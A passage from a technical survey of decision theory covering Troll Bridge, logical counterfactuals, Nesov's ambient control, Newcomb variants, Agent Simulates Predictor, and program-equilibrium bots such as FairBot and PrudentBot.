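4. So if it is provable that crossing pays −10, crossing pays −10. The theory can prove this too.
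5. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves that crossing pays −10, and the agent stays off the bridge.

Demski objects that the agent is certain the bridge would blow up if it crossed, when it should be unsure. The agent also reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He doesn't object to the decision not to cross, since the agent can't prove that its theory is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe.

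One commenter thought the reasoning was sane. To cross, the agent would have to have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do, so it shouldn't cross. Demski agreed that the reasoning isn't obviously wrong, but compared it to a chess player rejecting a move because only a madman would play it, before working out where the move leads. The move may seem mad to her only because she has rejected it. Demski's point seems right as a rule for evaluating acts, though a chess player can go on to examine the position, whereas the troll responds to the agent's reasons.

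The version with probabilities is worse for the agent. This agent compares the expected payoff of each act, conditional on taking it, and gives probability zero to anything its theory refutes. Its chicken rule is to take any act that has probability zero. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. Suppose again that the theory proves crossing yields −10 and the agent crosses. Its expected payoff for crossing was −10, which is worse than 0, so it must have crossed because of the chicken rule, and the bridge blows up. By Löb's theorem, crossing provably yields −10, so the agent refuses to cross.

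The agent refuses to cross however small the penalty for an explosion is. If the penalty were only 0.000001 and crossing safely still gained 10, an agent that weighed the risk should cross unless it was about 99.99999% sure of an explosion. Demski considers the refusal an outright mistake, and that seems right.

Demski compares the case to the smoking version of the chewing-gum problem. The agent at the bridge refuses to cross because crossing would be a sign that its logic is faulty, just as a simple EDT agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. He argues that agents who choose by proof treat their own acts as observations. They add "I cross" to what they know and work out what follows, much as EDT does. If he is right, replacing arrows with proofs loses one of the advantages Yudkowsky claimed for TDT over EDT.

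The example was originally aimed at proposals, made by several people, to tell genuine consequences from spurious ones by the length of their proofs. In one version, a commenter suggested to Slepnev that "if P, then Q" is spurious when the quickest way to prove it is to refute P or to prove Q outright. Slepnev replied that someone could defeat this test by changing the formal system so that some proofs become longer.

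*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues against the idea with a world where act 2 pays 5, and act 1 pays 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if not. The agent takes act 1 only if it can prove that act 1 pays 10. It can't, because that would amount to proving that arithmetic is consistent. The theory proves that act 1 pays 0, by an argument like the one about the bridge, although intuitively act 1 would have paid 10, since arithmetic is consistent. The proof doesn't rely on showing that the agent won't take act 1, because the theory can't prove that.

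Demski calls the result a catch-22 because agents with the chicken rule refuse to cross the bridge, while agents without it are open to ordinary spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls. He allows that the problem may be too hard to solve, in which case we would have to accept that agents are vulnerable to it.

### Random acts, experience and logical induction

Demski and Garrabrant argue that making an agent uncertain about what it will do doesn't remove the problem. Real agents always have some of this uncertainty, because hardware occasionally fails, but they point out that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the whole spurious argument for the case where it does.

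A commenter on Slepnev's post on the halting oracle suggested reasoning as if every run of the agent had a small chance of acting at random. Slepnev objected that in Newcomb's problem this works only if the agent and the predictor's copy make the same random choice. If their random choices are independent, an agent that expects to take both boxes will reason that, if it took one box at random, the copy would still have taken both and box B would be empty, so it takes both boxes, as it expected.

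An agent could also take each act occasionally, at moments it can't foresee, and learn from what happens. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an act may have different results when an agent takes it unpredictably. In their example, an applicant for a security guard job has an interviewer who can read her source code. The interviewer might overlook a single random theft, so stealing could turn out well as an experiment. But the interviewer would never hire someone who steals as a policy.

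Logical induction is a more systematic way to learn. It treats the probabilities of mathematical statements as prices in a market, and requires that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. An agent can use these prices to estimate its payoff conditional on each output.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* applies this to the five-and-ten problem and finds that such an agent need not learn to take the $10, because it can't observe the results of actions it doesn't take. Suppose it initially estimates that taking the $10 would gain it nothing. A trader who knows better can bet on what happens if the agent takes the $10, but the bet is called off whenever the agent takes the $5. The trader makes no profit, so the agent's estimate never has to improve.

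Making this agent experiment would settle some of those bets, but it would not protect it from the troll. Demski considers an agent that uses logical induction with occasional random acts and faces the bridge again and again, where the troll also punishes crossings made at random. It may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time and apparently learning that the bridge is safe. Then one day it finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing. (He reports this result without giving the proof.)

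### What would make a logical counterfactual true

These methods are all meant to give the agent usable estimates for acts it won't take, but none includes an account of what makes such an estimate correct. Demski and Garrabrant call logically impossible suppositions "counterlogicals" and note that most existing accounts of counterfactuals can't handle them.

Lewis's account is one of these, because it considers only possible worlds. If a program's code fixes its output as "one box", there is no possible world where that code outputs "both boxes". Every counterfactual that begins "if its output had been 'both boxes'" is therefore true by default, whether it ends with the agent getting $1,000 or $1 billion.

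The philosopher Timothy Williamson defends this verdict. He thinks some of these statements sound false because we follow a rule of thumb. Once we accept that if P had been true, Q would have been true, we reject the claim that Q would have been false. The rule is reliable for ordinary suppositions, but he argues that it gives wrong answers for impossible ones. He also thinks that making exceptions for impossible suppositions would mean giving up useful principles of logic.

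Daniel Nolan adds impossible worlds to the possible ones and counts some as closer than others. In his example, if Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, which is impossible with ruler and compass, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared. This seems true, and it seems false that they *would* have cared. We can treat the two statements differently on Nolan's approach.

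Williamson's view doesn't refute FDT, because an agent might use a diagram or some other device to compare her options without relying on counterfactuals in English. But the device still has to assign different payoffs to different outputs, and someone has to justify those payoffs. Nolan's approach allows the distinctions FDT needs but doesn't settle them. In one impossible world, the agent's computation has a different output and the predictor's model of her changes with it, while in another the output changes but the model doesn't. One-boxers need the first world to be closer and two-boxers need the second, so their disagreement becomes one about closeness. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no general account that would settle it.

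Demski and Garrabrant observe that people have no trouble choosing a $10 bill over a $5 bill. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may think, "I'd have to be blind to take the five." That prediction is odd but harmless, since she still takes the $10. A formal agent can make an equally odd prediction about taking the $10 while taking the $5. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making does something here that nobody yet understands.

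*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) avoids part of the difficulty by dropping the demand for proof. It examines when agents will keep their own properties over time. Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle for agents that had to prove their actions met some standard, but Stuart Armstrong had noticed that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. On that basis, the paper sketches positive results for several versions of UDT. But which agents remain stable is a separate question from what an untaken act would have led to, and the probabilistic version of Troll Bridge shows that replacing proofs with probabilities isn't enough to answer the second question.

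## Using the method on numbers, definitions and other abstract objects

An agent that chooses by proof never has to run world(). It only proves statements about what world() returns, and it can also prove statements about things that aren't programs. In *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control*, the 2010 sequel to his post on constant programs, Nesov therefore applies the method to anything that axioms can define, such as a number or an infinite set. He says that in principle nothing is exempt from this kind of control. Such control is more modest than power over arithmetic.

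### Definitions and the values they pick out

The agent reasons in a formal theory, such as Peano arithmetic or ZFC, the usual axioms for set theory. Nesov adds two constants to the theory, A for the agent's actual act and O for the actual outcome, along with axioms that define them. In Newcomb's problem these axioms would describe the two programs, and a moral argument would read "if A = 1, then O = 1,000,000".

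The agent doesn't use the fact that the axioms for O came from a program. They could instead define O as the smallest number with some property, without giving any way to calculate it. O doesn't have to be a number or anything that happens in time. The axioms for A can also take any form, as long as they pick out the act the agent actually takes. Nesov concludes that ambient control needs determinism only in the step from a definition to the thing it defines. The thing itself could be random or a static structure.

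A and O each have just one value, perhaps 2 for A and 1,000 for O. These values alone don't help the agent choose, because "2" contains no information about how the agent works and "1,000" contains none about the world. The agent has to reason from the definitions of A and O, and two definitions of the same number can differ in how they depend on the agent.

Nesov's earlier argument showed that an agent would contradict itself if it proved too early which act it would take. Proving the outcome too early can cause the same problem. Suppose an agent has proved that O = 1,000, still has time to search, and then proves "if A = 1, then O = 500". A = 1 now implies a contradiction, so the agent can also prove that A = 1 implies an enormous outcome, and it takes act 1. Its theory then implies that O is both 1,000 and 500, which is impossible if the theory is consistent.

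If an agent can work out the value of O before it decides, it won't find an act that leads to any other value, so O is outside its control.

The agent also needs a list of acts in a form it can carry out, such as "1" and "2". The symbol A doesn't belong on the list, although it equals one of the entries, because "do A" only means "do whatever you are going to do". Similarly, "if A = A, then O = O" is true but doesn't help the agent choose. The outcomes must also be explicit so that the agent can compare them.

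### A procedure and a toy case

Nesov gives the name "possible worlds" to the outcomes that appear in the agent's proved moral arguments. There is one for each act, though several acts may share the same one. If a definition leads to only one possible world, he says that it is constant with respect to that agent. This suggests a way to find out whether you control something:

1. Write down a definition of the object.
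2. Look for everything in the definition that depends on your own output, including things that don't mention you by name.
3. For each output you could give, try to prove what the object would then be.
4. Count the different results. If every output provably leads to the same one, the object is outside your control.
5. If there are several results, return the output that leads to the best one.

Let N be 7 if you return 1, and 8 if you return anything else. You can prove that N is prime if you return 1 and not prime otherwise, so if you want N to be prime, you should return 1.

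Your output doesn't affect whether 7 is prime. You can prove that 7 is prime by checking that 2 doesn't divide it, since 3 × 3 is already more than 7. This proof doesn't involve you, and it holds whatever you output.

Suppose you return 1, so that N is 7. You determined which number fits the definition of N, and therefore whether N is prime, but you didn't determine any of 7's properties, including whether it is prime. "N" and "7" aren't interchangeable in a statement about what depends on your output, because if you had returned 2, "N" would have referred to 8, while "7" would still have referred to 7.

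The next table shows the results of applying the procedure to other definitions. As before, agent2() is a differently written program that always returns the same output as you.

| Definition | If you return 1 | If you return 2 | Does it depend on you whether the number is prime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 if you return 1, otherwise 8 | 7 | 8 | Yes |
| 7 if you return 1, otherwise 11 | 7 | 11 | No, although the number itself does |
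| 7 plus zero times your output | 7 | 7 | No |
| The smallest number above 6 whose sum with agent2()'s output is even | 7 | 8 | Yes |

The third definition refers to your output, but the number is the same whatever you return. The number in the last definition depends on your output because agent2() returns what you return, although the definition doesn't refer to you. If you can't prove that the two outputs are equal, you won't discover this dependence and may wrongly treat the number as fixed.

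A failed search doesn't show that something is outside your control. If N were 7 when you return 1 and the result of an enormous calculation otherwise, you might be able to prove only the value 7, because you couldn't work out the other one.

Whether N is fixed also depends on the agent. An onlooker with enough time could trace your program and prove that N is 7. For her, N is as fixed as 7 is, because it depends on your output and not on hers. So Nesov's claim that nothing is exempt in principle means only that the method applies to anything with a definition. For any particular agent, most definitions will turn out to be constant.

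### Preference as a definition

The agent uses outcomes only to rank its acts, so Nesov replaces O with U, a constant for the utility that actually results. He calls the definition of U the agent's preference. A preference here is a set of axioms that fix one number, rather than a desire or a ranking of options as in ordinary speech. In the toy case, the preference could be "U is 1 if N is prime and 0 if it isn't", together with the definition of N.

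On this account, a decision problem consists of a definition of A and a definition of U, and neither has to mention the other. The agent connects them by finding what Nesov calls a utility function. A function F qualifies if it meets two conditions:

- The agent can prove that F(A) = U.
- For every possible act X, the agent can prove that F(X) = Z, where Z is an explicit utility such as 0 or 1.

In the toy case, let F(x) be 1 if x is 1, and 0 otherwise. If A is 1, then N is 7 and U is 1. If A is anything else, then N is 8 and U is 0. Either way, F(A) = U. The agent can easily calculate that F(1) = 1 and F(2) = 0, so it returns 1.

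The second condition is there to exclude a trick. A function that always has the value U, whatever its input, satisfies F(A) = U trivially. But the agent doesn't yet know which number U is, so this function gives it no way to compare its acts. (Nesov reworded his definition after posting it, to rule out such cases.)

Each value of F yields a moral argument. If A = X, then F(A) = F(X) = Z. Since U = F(A), it follows that U = Z. Once the agent has such an argument for every action, it no longer needs the original definition of U, because the arguments and the definition of A together determine U.

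Nesov also argues that the agent can't recover two utility functions that disagree about a possible act. If F(X) = 5 and G(X) = 10, the agent has two moral arguments that give X different payoffs. It could then prove an enormous payoff for X, as in the earlier case of two payoffs for taking both boxes, and would take X even though its theory had ruled X out.

F and G must therefore agree on every act the agent could take, though they may differ on other inputs. The proof assumes that the agent still has time to prove the enormous payoff after finding both functions. Nesov doesn't formalise this assumption and lists it first among his open problems.

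The proof also assumes that the agent takes the act with the highest proved utility, so it doesn't apply to the agent that takes the $5 in the five-and-ten problem. That agent's theory contains a short genuine proof that taking the $10 pays $10 and a spurious proof that it pays nothing. Each proof yields a function that meets Nesov's conditions, but the two functions assign different utilities to taking the $10.

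Even where the function is unique, only F(A) is guaranteed to be correct. As with moral arguments in general, the function's values for the other acts may not be correct logical counterfactuals.

As a shortcut, one commenter suggested that the agent could describe the world as a function world(X), where X ranges over possible agents, work out which agent does best, and do what that agent would do. It could then prove things about its own decision without contradiction. But whoever writes world(X) has to decide where X appears, and may overlook a predictor that runs agent2(), which is the explicit dependence bias that Nesov warned against.

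### The prime number in box B

*Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Gardner's *Scientific American* column for March 1974, consists mostly of Nozick's response to readers' letters. Nozick describes a version of the problem that Newcomb suggested. The predictor puts a slip of paper with a number on it in the second box, and the player gets the million only if the number is prime. The predictor writes a prime if and only if it predicts that the player will take just that box. Newcomb thought this would embarrass anyone who holds that the choice causes the earlier prediction, since no choice can determine whether a number is prime.

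Yudkowsky attributes the problem to Gardner and makes box B transparent, so that the agent can read the number. The number is large, and she has no calculator or other way to test whether it is prime. He quotes Gardner as saying that you obviously can't "by the act of will" make the number change from prime to composite.

Nozick answers, on behalf of the people Newcomb wanted to challenge, that the choice affects which number the predictor writes down, not whether that number is prime. This is the distinction between N and 7. Suppose the paper shows 1,000,003. The description "the number the predictor wrote" refers to a prime if the agent's output is "one box" and a composite number if it is "both boxes", but the numeral "1,000,003" refers to the same number whatever she does. A timeless decision theorist can give this answer without claiming that the choice causes anything in the past.

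Yudkowsky agrees that nobody can change whether a number is prime, but adds that nobody can change their own decision either, because an agent's deliberation, like a primality test, has one fixed output. Gardner wanted the contents of the box to seem as fixed as possible, so he made them depend on the output of an abstract computation. Yudkowsky finds this interesting because he thinks a decision is also the output of an abstract computation.

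This reply succeeds against the argument that a fixed output can't be under anyone's control, since by that argument the agent's own decision wouldn't be under her control either. But the two computations differ, because the agent's deliberation helps produce her decision and plays no part in testing whether 1,000,003 is prime. The one-boxer still needs Nozick's point about which number the predictor writes.

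The agent also reads the number before she chooses, so the dispute over observations arises again. If she holds "the paper shows 1,000,003" fixed while she considers each output, her choice doesn't affect whether she gets the million, and she takes both boxes. A UDT agent compares policies and takes one box, because that policy leads the predictor to write a prime. EDT also recommends one box here, because her act is evidence about a number she can't test for primality. If she had a calculator, she would know whether she would get the million, as in Drescher's transparent-box problem, and EDT would then recommend both boxes.

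EDT and FDT disagree even without a calculator in a variant with a lottery. The lottery draws a number independently of the agent's choice and pays $2,000,000 if the number is composite. Suppose the lottery number happens to match the number in box B, and the predictor never errs. If the agent takes one box, the shared number is prime, so she gets $1,000,000 from the box and nothing from the lottery. If she takes both, the number is composite, so she gets $1,000 from box A and $2,000,000 from the lottery. EDT therefore recommends taking both boxes, as does CDT, for its usual reason.

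FDT recommends one box. A defender explained that the number in the box is sensitive to the agent's action and the lottery's number isn't, so she shouldn't imagine them varying together. When she supposes that she takes both boxes, she supposes that the number in box B is different and the lottery's number is the same, even though she can see that they match. Comparing two policies shows why she might want to reason this way:

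| Lottery's number | Always take one box | Take both if the numbers match, otherwise one |
|---|---|---|
| Prime | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Composite | $3,000,000 | $3,000,000, or $2,001,000 if the predictor uses the lottery's number |

The second policy never does better than the first and sometimes does worse. The evidence that impressed the EDT agent arises because the numbers can match on a composite only for someone who would take both boxes on seeing the match. An evidentialist can still reply that the agent is looking at a match now, and that people who take both boxes at this point leave with about twice as much as those who take one. The lottery doesn't settle that dispute, but it is a case where FDT and EDT disagree because two descriptions pick out the same number and only one of them depends on the agent.

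### "Logical control"

In an exchange on LessWrong, Yudkowsky used "logical control" for an agent's power over the output of a fixed function that contains her. He considered the idea essentially the same as timeless control, and said that as far as he knew, Drescher was the only other person who accepted it.

His example starts with the complete state of the universe a billion years ago and a function that calculates, from that state, whether you will raise your hand today. You could know the state without knowing the output, because you haven't done the calculation. But you can work out that the output is "yes" exactly when your deliberation leads you to raise your hand. If you prefer "yes", you raise it, and so determine the output of a function whose input was complete long before you were born. Yudkowsky adds that one could regard the whole universe as a big function of this kind.

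Drescher agreed with the substance but objected to the word "control" because it suggests causing. He preferred to say that we *choose* the output, or have a choice about it. He compared this to materialists who give up the word "soul" and keep "consciousness", except that causes, unlike souls, are real. He was happy to speak of control when a choice causes its result in the ordinary way, even if the thing controlled is ultimately mathematical. To Yudkowsky, "choose" sounded more misleading because it suggests that several outcomes are really possible, whereas "control" fits better with determinism. Drescher answered that the alternatives are only suppositions the chooser makes, so they don't conflict with determinism.

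Both men regarded this as a question of terminology, but Drescher's usage has an advantage in arguments with causal decision theorists. They insist that an agent doesn't control the prediction in Newcomb's problem, which is true in Drescher's terms. The remaining question is whether the agent should take into account things that she has a choice about but doesn't cause.

Yudkowsky also asked whether physics is anything more than mathematics, and whether physical causes are more basic than logical ones. Drescher was unsure, but pointed out that physical laws, together with the initial conditions, compactly specify everything in space and time. Nobody has offered a similarly compact set of rules for logical dependence.

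Nesov pointed out that logical control works only through information that both sides already have. Suppose you send a perfect simulation of your mind away on a spaceship. As long as neither of you receives anything from outside, you run the same computation, so you can determine what happens on the ship faster than light could reach it. This still works if you both receive the same news at the same point in your deliberations. But if you learn something that the simulation doesn't, you can't use it to influence the ship, so logical control can't carry a message.

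### Whether dependence amounts to control

Some readers doubted that "control" was the right word for abstract objects. One considered the parity of the number of his open eyes, which he can make odd by winking and even by opening or shutting both. The parity is a function of what he does, but he wouldn't say that he controls it, because it is abstract. He would be comfortable saying that he controlled a lamp that lit up whenever the number was odd.

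Another commenter asked why the parity should count as more abstract than whether his eyes are open, since both are about equally far from the underlying physics. The objection weakens the contrast with the lamp, because "the lamp is on" also describes an enormous number of particles in a few words. But it doesn't apply to objects like N, which describes no physical object.

Nesov answered that the role of control in decision theory is to present the consequences of an agent's possible decisions so that she can evaluate them according to her preference. Anything that fills this role counts as control. If someone can value mathematical objects, an account of control has to cover them too. He added that one can treat the real world as just another mathematical structure.

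The first commenter worried that the choice of words seemed to matter so much. An agent might make an effort if she thought she was controlling something as real as her laptop, but not if she thought a nonexistent abstraction was just a function of her behaviour. He pointed out that there are infinitely many such functions. Nesov's definition partly answers this worry, because parity, like any other function of an agent's behaviour, makes no difference to her choice unless her definition of U depends on it.

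This means that control by itself gives an agent no reason to act, and that Nesov's definition doesn't favour his theory over its rivals. Anyone can gain control of something by defining a new number like N. A causal theorist also presents the consequences of possible acts for evaluation, by asking what each act would cause. To show that provable dependence is a better way to do this, Nesov would have to rely on the arguments about Newcomb's problem.

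### Caring about mathematical structures

If the agent can influence abstract objects, someone has to decide which of them matter. Nesov thinks people can care about structures that have nothing to do with the real world, including ones that don't contain the person who cares or anything like time. When a commenter used improving Tolkien's world as an example of an arbitrary goal, Nesov replied that people do care about Middle-earth to some tiny extent, even though it doesn't exist.

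The commenter objected that there is no standard measure over all mathematical structures, and not even a clean definition of "all". A measure gives each structure a weight, so that an agent can add up how well an act does across them. Without weights, the agent gets no advice. Suppose she wants the numbers that definitions pick out to be prime. Returning 1 makes "7 if you return 1, otherwise 8" prime, but only returning 2 makes "8 if you return 1, otherwise 7" prime. If nothing else depends on her output, she should return 1 if the first definition has more weight and 2 if the second does. She can't use evidence to choose the weights, because the definitions are equally legitimate and neither describes anything she could observe.

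Nesov replied that logic can deal with whole classes of structures at once, without listing them all. He considered the weights part of a person's preference and didn't expect there to be a standard set. His formal account needs no separate measure, since the definition of U already combines everything the agent cares about into one number. But whoever writes that definition still has to choose the weights. Two people who agree on every fact and theorem could weight the two definitions differently and act in opposite ways without either making a mistake.

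Another worry was that preferences about abstract objects would add all the problems of the philosophy of mathematics to those of ethics. For example, the continuum hypothesis is a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that ZFC, if consistent, can neither prove nor refute. Suppose U is 1 if the agent returns 1 and the hypothesis is true, or returns 2 and the hypothesis is false, and 0 otherwise. An agent that reasons in ZFC can't prove the value of U for either act. It should return 1 if it adopts the hypothesis as an extra axiom, and 2 if it adopts the negation.

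Nesov admitted the prospect was scary. He had hoped to avoid it by limiting preferences to the behaviour of programs, as Dai does in UDT. But once he allowed other kinds of definitions, he saw no easy way to translate them into statements about programs, and thought there might be no general way to do it.

The commenter doubted that human goals extend to abstract structures in any unique way, because evolution shaped those goals in a setting with one obvious reality. He predicted that theorists would end up with many conflicting decision theories, and that tiny differences in framing would lead people to act in completely different ways. He expected a theory with some notion of which worlds are real to avoid these problems, since it would stay close to how people already think. Nesov thought the notion of a "real world" was useless for foundational work, though one might recover a fuzzy outline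 of it, as one can with "chair" or "anger". He also rejected the idea of extending human goals, and said the task is to find out what they already are. That assumes people's goals already have definite implications for cases like the mirror-image definitions, which the commenter doubted.

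## When reasoners predict one another: what order remains

A decision can determine a prediction made last week, or the value of a definition that has no date, so what depends on a decision need not come after it. But some order remains, because a computation can use another's result only if it can work out that result.

### Logical time

Suppose a vending machine will set its price on Friday by running a ten-line program. On Monday, a customer reads the program, works out that the price will be $3, and sets aside $3. The machine calculates the price four days after she decides, but its calculation comes first in logical time, the order in which reasoners come to know facts about one another's computations. This is because her decision depends on the program's result, and the program is too simple to predict her decision.

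*In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (Demski, 2018) gives an example from chess. A player thinks about moving her bishop, plays out the game in her head, sees that she would lose, and makes another move. The imagined game is logically earlier than the real one because her real move depends on how the imagined game ends. Two players who try to predict each other are both trying to be logically later, which isn't always wise. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver does well to be the one predicted, provided the prediction is that she will go straight.

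The title of Demski's post refers to simpler versions of a game, including the same game between players who have had less time to think. A reasoner can examine these as if they were earlier rounds. She could then play tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, in a prisoner's dilemma she will face only once. However, almost any outcome can be stable in a repeated game, including one where both players nearly always defect.

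Demski offers logical time as an aid to intuition and doesn't want anyone to define it formally. One rough model orders theorems by the length of their proofs. But reasoners also differ in their axioms, and stronger axioms can make a proof shorter. If one reasoner can search longer proofs and the other has stronger axioms, each may be able to predict the other.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

In April 2010, Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which being the better reasoner hurts the agent. The predictor has too little computing power to simulate the agent, but it knows how she makes decisions and how much she can compute. The agent follows UDT and can fully simulate the predictor. Drescher credits Dai and others with similar prisoner's dilemmas.

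1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns what is in box B. Call the amount X.
2. She treats X as settled whichever output she considers, so one box pays X and both boxes pay X + $1,000.
3. She takes both boxes.
4. The predictor can foresee all this from its general knowledge of her, without knowing the details of her reasoning. It leaves box B empty.
5. X is therefore zero, and she leaves with $1,000.

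A simpler agent, unable to simulate the predictor and known to take one box, would get $1,000,000.

*Example decision theory problem* (Slepnev, 2011) restates the problem in terms of proofs. The agent searches all proofs up to a large length M and takes the act with the highest proved payoff. The predictor searches only up to a much smaller length N, but has an extra axiom stating that the agent's theory is consistent. The predictor can prove that the agent will find proofs that one box pays X and both boxes pay X + $1,000. If the agent still took one box, it must also have proved that one box pays more than X + $1,000. The agent's theory would then have proved two different payoffs for an act the agent actually performs, which a consistent theory can't do. So the predictor concludes that the agent will take both boxes.

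The problem is consistent, although some commenters thought it contradicted itself because the prediction depends on the agent when the predictor reasons but stays fixed when the agent reasons. The prediction is correct, and so is the agent's simulation of it. She loses the million because she holds the prediction fixed while comparing her acts.

Another commenter called the predictor's extra axiom an unfair advantage. The predictor couldn't complete its proof without the axiom. The agent can't have a matching one, because two theories that each assert the other's consistency would both be inconsistent.

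The 2015 post *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* shows that the outcome depends heavily on which advantages the agent and the predictor each have. It uses Peano arithmetic and ZFC, a stronger theory that can prove Peano arithmetic sound.

| | Agent | Predictor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case | ZFC, limited proof length | Arithmetic, no limit | One box, $1,000,000 |
| Second case | Arithmetic, no limit | ZFC, limited proof length | Both boxes, $1,000 |

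In the first case, the agent's search ends after a known number of steps, so arithmetic can prove its result by tracing every step, and ZFC can prove that arithmetic can do this. The agent can therefore prove that the predictor will expect one-boxing exactly when she takes one box, so she takes one box. In the second case, arithmetic can prove what the prediction is by tracing the predictor's limited search. But it can't prove that the prediction will match her act, because it can't prove that ZFC is consistent. She therefore sees only a fixed amount in box B and an extra $1,000 for taking both boxes.

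More reasoning therefore hurts an agent who can calculate the prediction but can't prove that it tracks her. A commenter suggested that taking both boxes might be right for such an agent, given what her theory can prove, but still worried that the theory proves that one-boxing pays nothing and doesn't prove that it pays $1,000,000.

The agent could avoid the problem by not simulating the predictor, or by ignoring what she finds. But UDT as Slepnev had formalised it had no rule for when to stop thinking, and the aim was a general theory that would imply this advice without the person posing the problem having to supply it.

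The same weakness appears in bargaining. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Slepnev's example of a game between a human and a UDT agent that can simulate the human. Each writes down an integer from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the amount they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. If the human writes h, the agent's best reply is 10 − h. A human who understands this writes 9, and the agent predicts this perfectly and writes 1.

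### Programs that read each other's code

Mutual prediction can also lead to cooperation. Suppose two people each submit a program to play a single prisoner's dilemma, and each program can read the other's code. Several economists independently discovered a program that cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. *Loebian cooperation version 2*, a write-up by Slepnev, uses this program to show that mutual cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither person could gain by submitting a different program. But two such programs defect against each other if their code differs by even a single character.

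A program could instead simulate its opponent. If both do this, each simulation contains another and neither ever finishes. Slepnev's programs in *AI cooperation in practice* avoid this regress because they never run each other. Each cooperates if it proves that both will give the same output.

Slepnev began with a single program that searches for a proof that it returns 1, returns 1 if it finds one, and otherwise returns 0. Several readers expected 0 because they thought the program would need to have its answer before it could give it. Slepnev showed that it returns 1. If a short enough proof exists, the program finds it and returns 1, so the proved statement is true. The program can verify this from its own code, and a version of Löb's theorem with limits on proof length then supplies the proof. The argument for two programs is the same, with "both give the same output" as the statement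 to prove.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a simpler program, FairBot, which cooperates if arithmetic proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If arithmetic is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, so the outcome isn't obvious. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates".

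1. By the second program's code, if A is provable, then B is true. By the first program's code, if B is provable, then A is true.
2. Suppose that "A and B" is provable. Then A and B are each provable.
3. By step 1, both are then true.
4. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true. Arithmetic can prove this, because it follows from the code.
5. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves "A and B".
6. Each program finds that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

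The argument leads to cooperation rather than defection because each program looks for a proof of cooperation and defects only if it finds none. The programs don't need identical code. Even FairBots that reason in different formal systems can cooperate, as long as the systems share a suitable core.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, though it would gain by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a fault, and compare the unconditional cooperator to a cold virus. The virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, but nobody thinks they should cooperate in return by infecting their friends. PrudentBot corrects the fault by cooperating only if two statements can be proved. The first, that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, must be provable in arithmetic. The second, that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always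 defects, must be provable in arithmetic with the added axiom that arithmetic is consistent.

| Opponent | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| Always defects | Defects | Defects |
| Cooperates only with identical code | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates |

The second proof needs the extra axiom. Showing that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires knowing that arithmetic doesn't prove the falsehood "DefectBot cooperates", and arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Without the axiom, PrudentBot would defect against its own copies. The reference to a third program is also necessary, because once arithmetic has proved that FairBot will cooperate, an agent that looks only at how its opponent treats it can't distinguish FairBot from an unconditional cooperator.

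Barasz and colleagues also show why it is hard to call any such program the best. PrudentBot does badly against TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. They don't conclude that intelligent agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, because their programs need perfectly reliable access to each other's code and perhaps an impractical amount of computation. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023) likewise says that full transparency is often unrealistic, and studies agents that have only partial information about each other.

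### A digit of pi in place of the coin

An agent could handle Agent Simulates Predictor the way UDT handles counterfactual mugging, by choosing a policy before she works out the prediction. But this requires her not to update on a logical fact, and it is less clear that she should ignore a logical fact than an empirical one like the coin flip in counterfactual mugging.

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) tests the idea. Omega has found that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8. Because the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. Had it been odd, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if she would have paid had it been even. To someone who hasn't calculated the digit, a policy of paying is worth $4,950, as with the coin. Once she has calculated it, she knows that the case in which she gains was never possible.

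One might hope to profit without paying. Suppose the agent's rule is:

```
if the digit is odd: pay
otherwise: refuse
```

If the digit is odd, as the 10,001st is, running this program gives "pay", so Omega might seem bound to reward her. If the digit is even, she keeps her $100. Nesov answers that Omega replaces "the digit is odd" with "false" before running her program. The altered program gives "refuse", so Omega withholds the $10,000.

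Dai objected that there is no objective answer to what someone would do if an odd digit were even. Omega can simulate a different coin flip by running the agent's program on the input "tails", but with pi the result depends on which parts of the program Omega chooses to alter. He asked what Omega would do with an agent who had to imagine that 0 was odd. Nesov accepted that this change would affect much more of her reasoning, but thought it differed from the case of pi only in degree. Dai also proposed another reason to pay. An agent who calculates that the digit is even can't tell whether she is the original or Omega's altered copy, so she can't be sure that the digit really is even.

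Slepnev (2012), in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, gives an argument for paying that doesn't rely on copies. An AI that can't calculate the digit must write a program to deal with Omega on its behalf, and that program will have all the computing power it needs. The AI decides only whether the program should pay, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. With both equally likely, the AI should accept. The program must then pay even when the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

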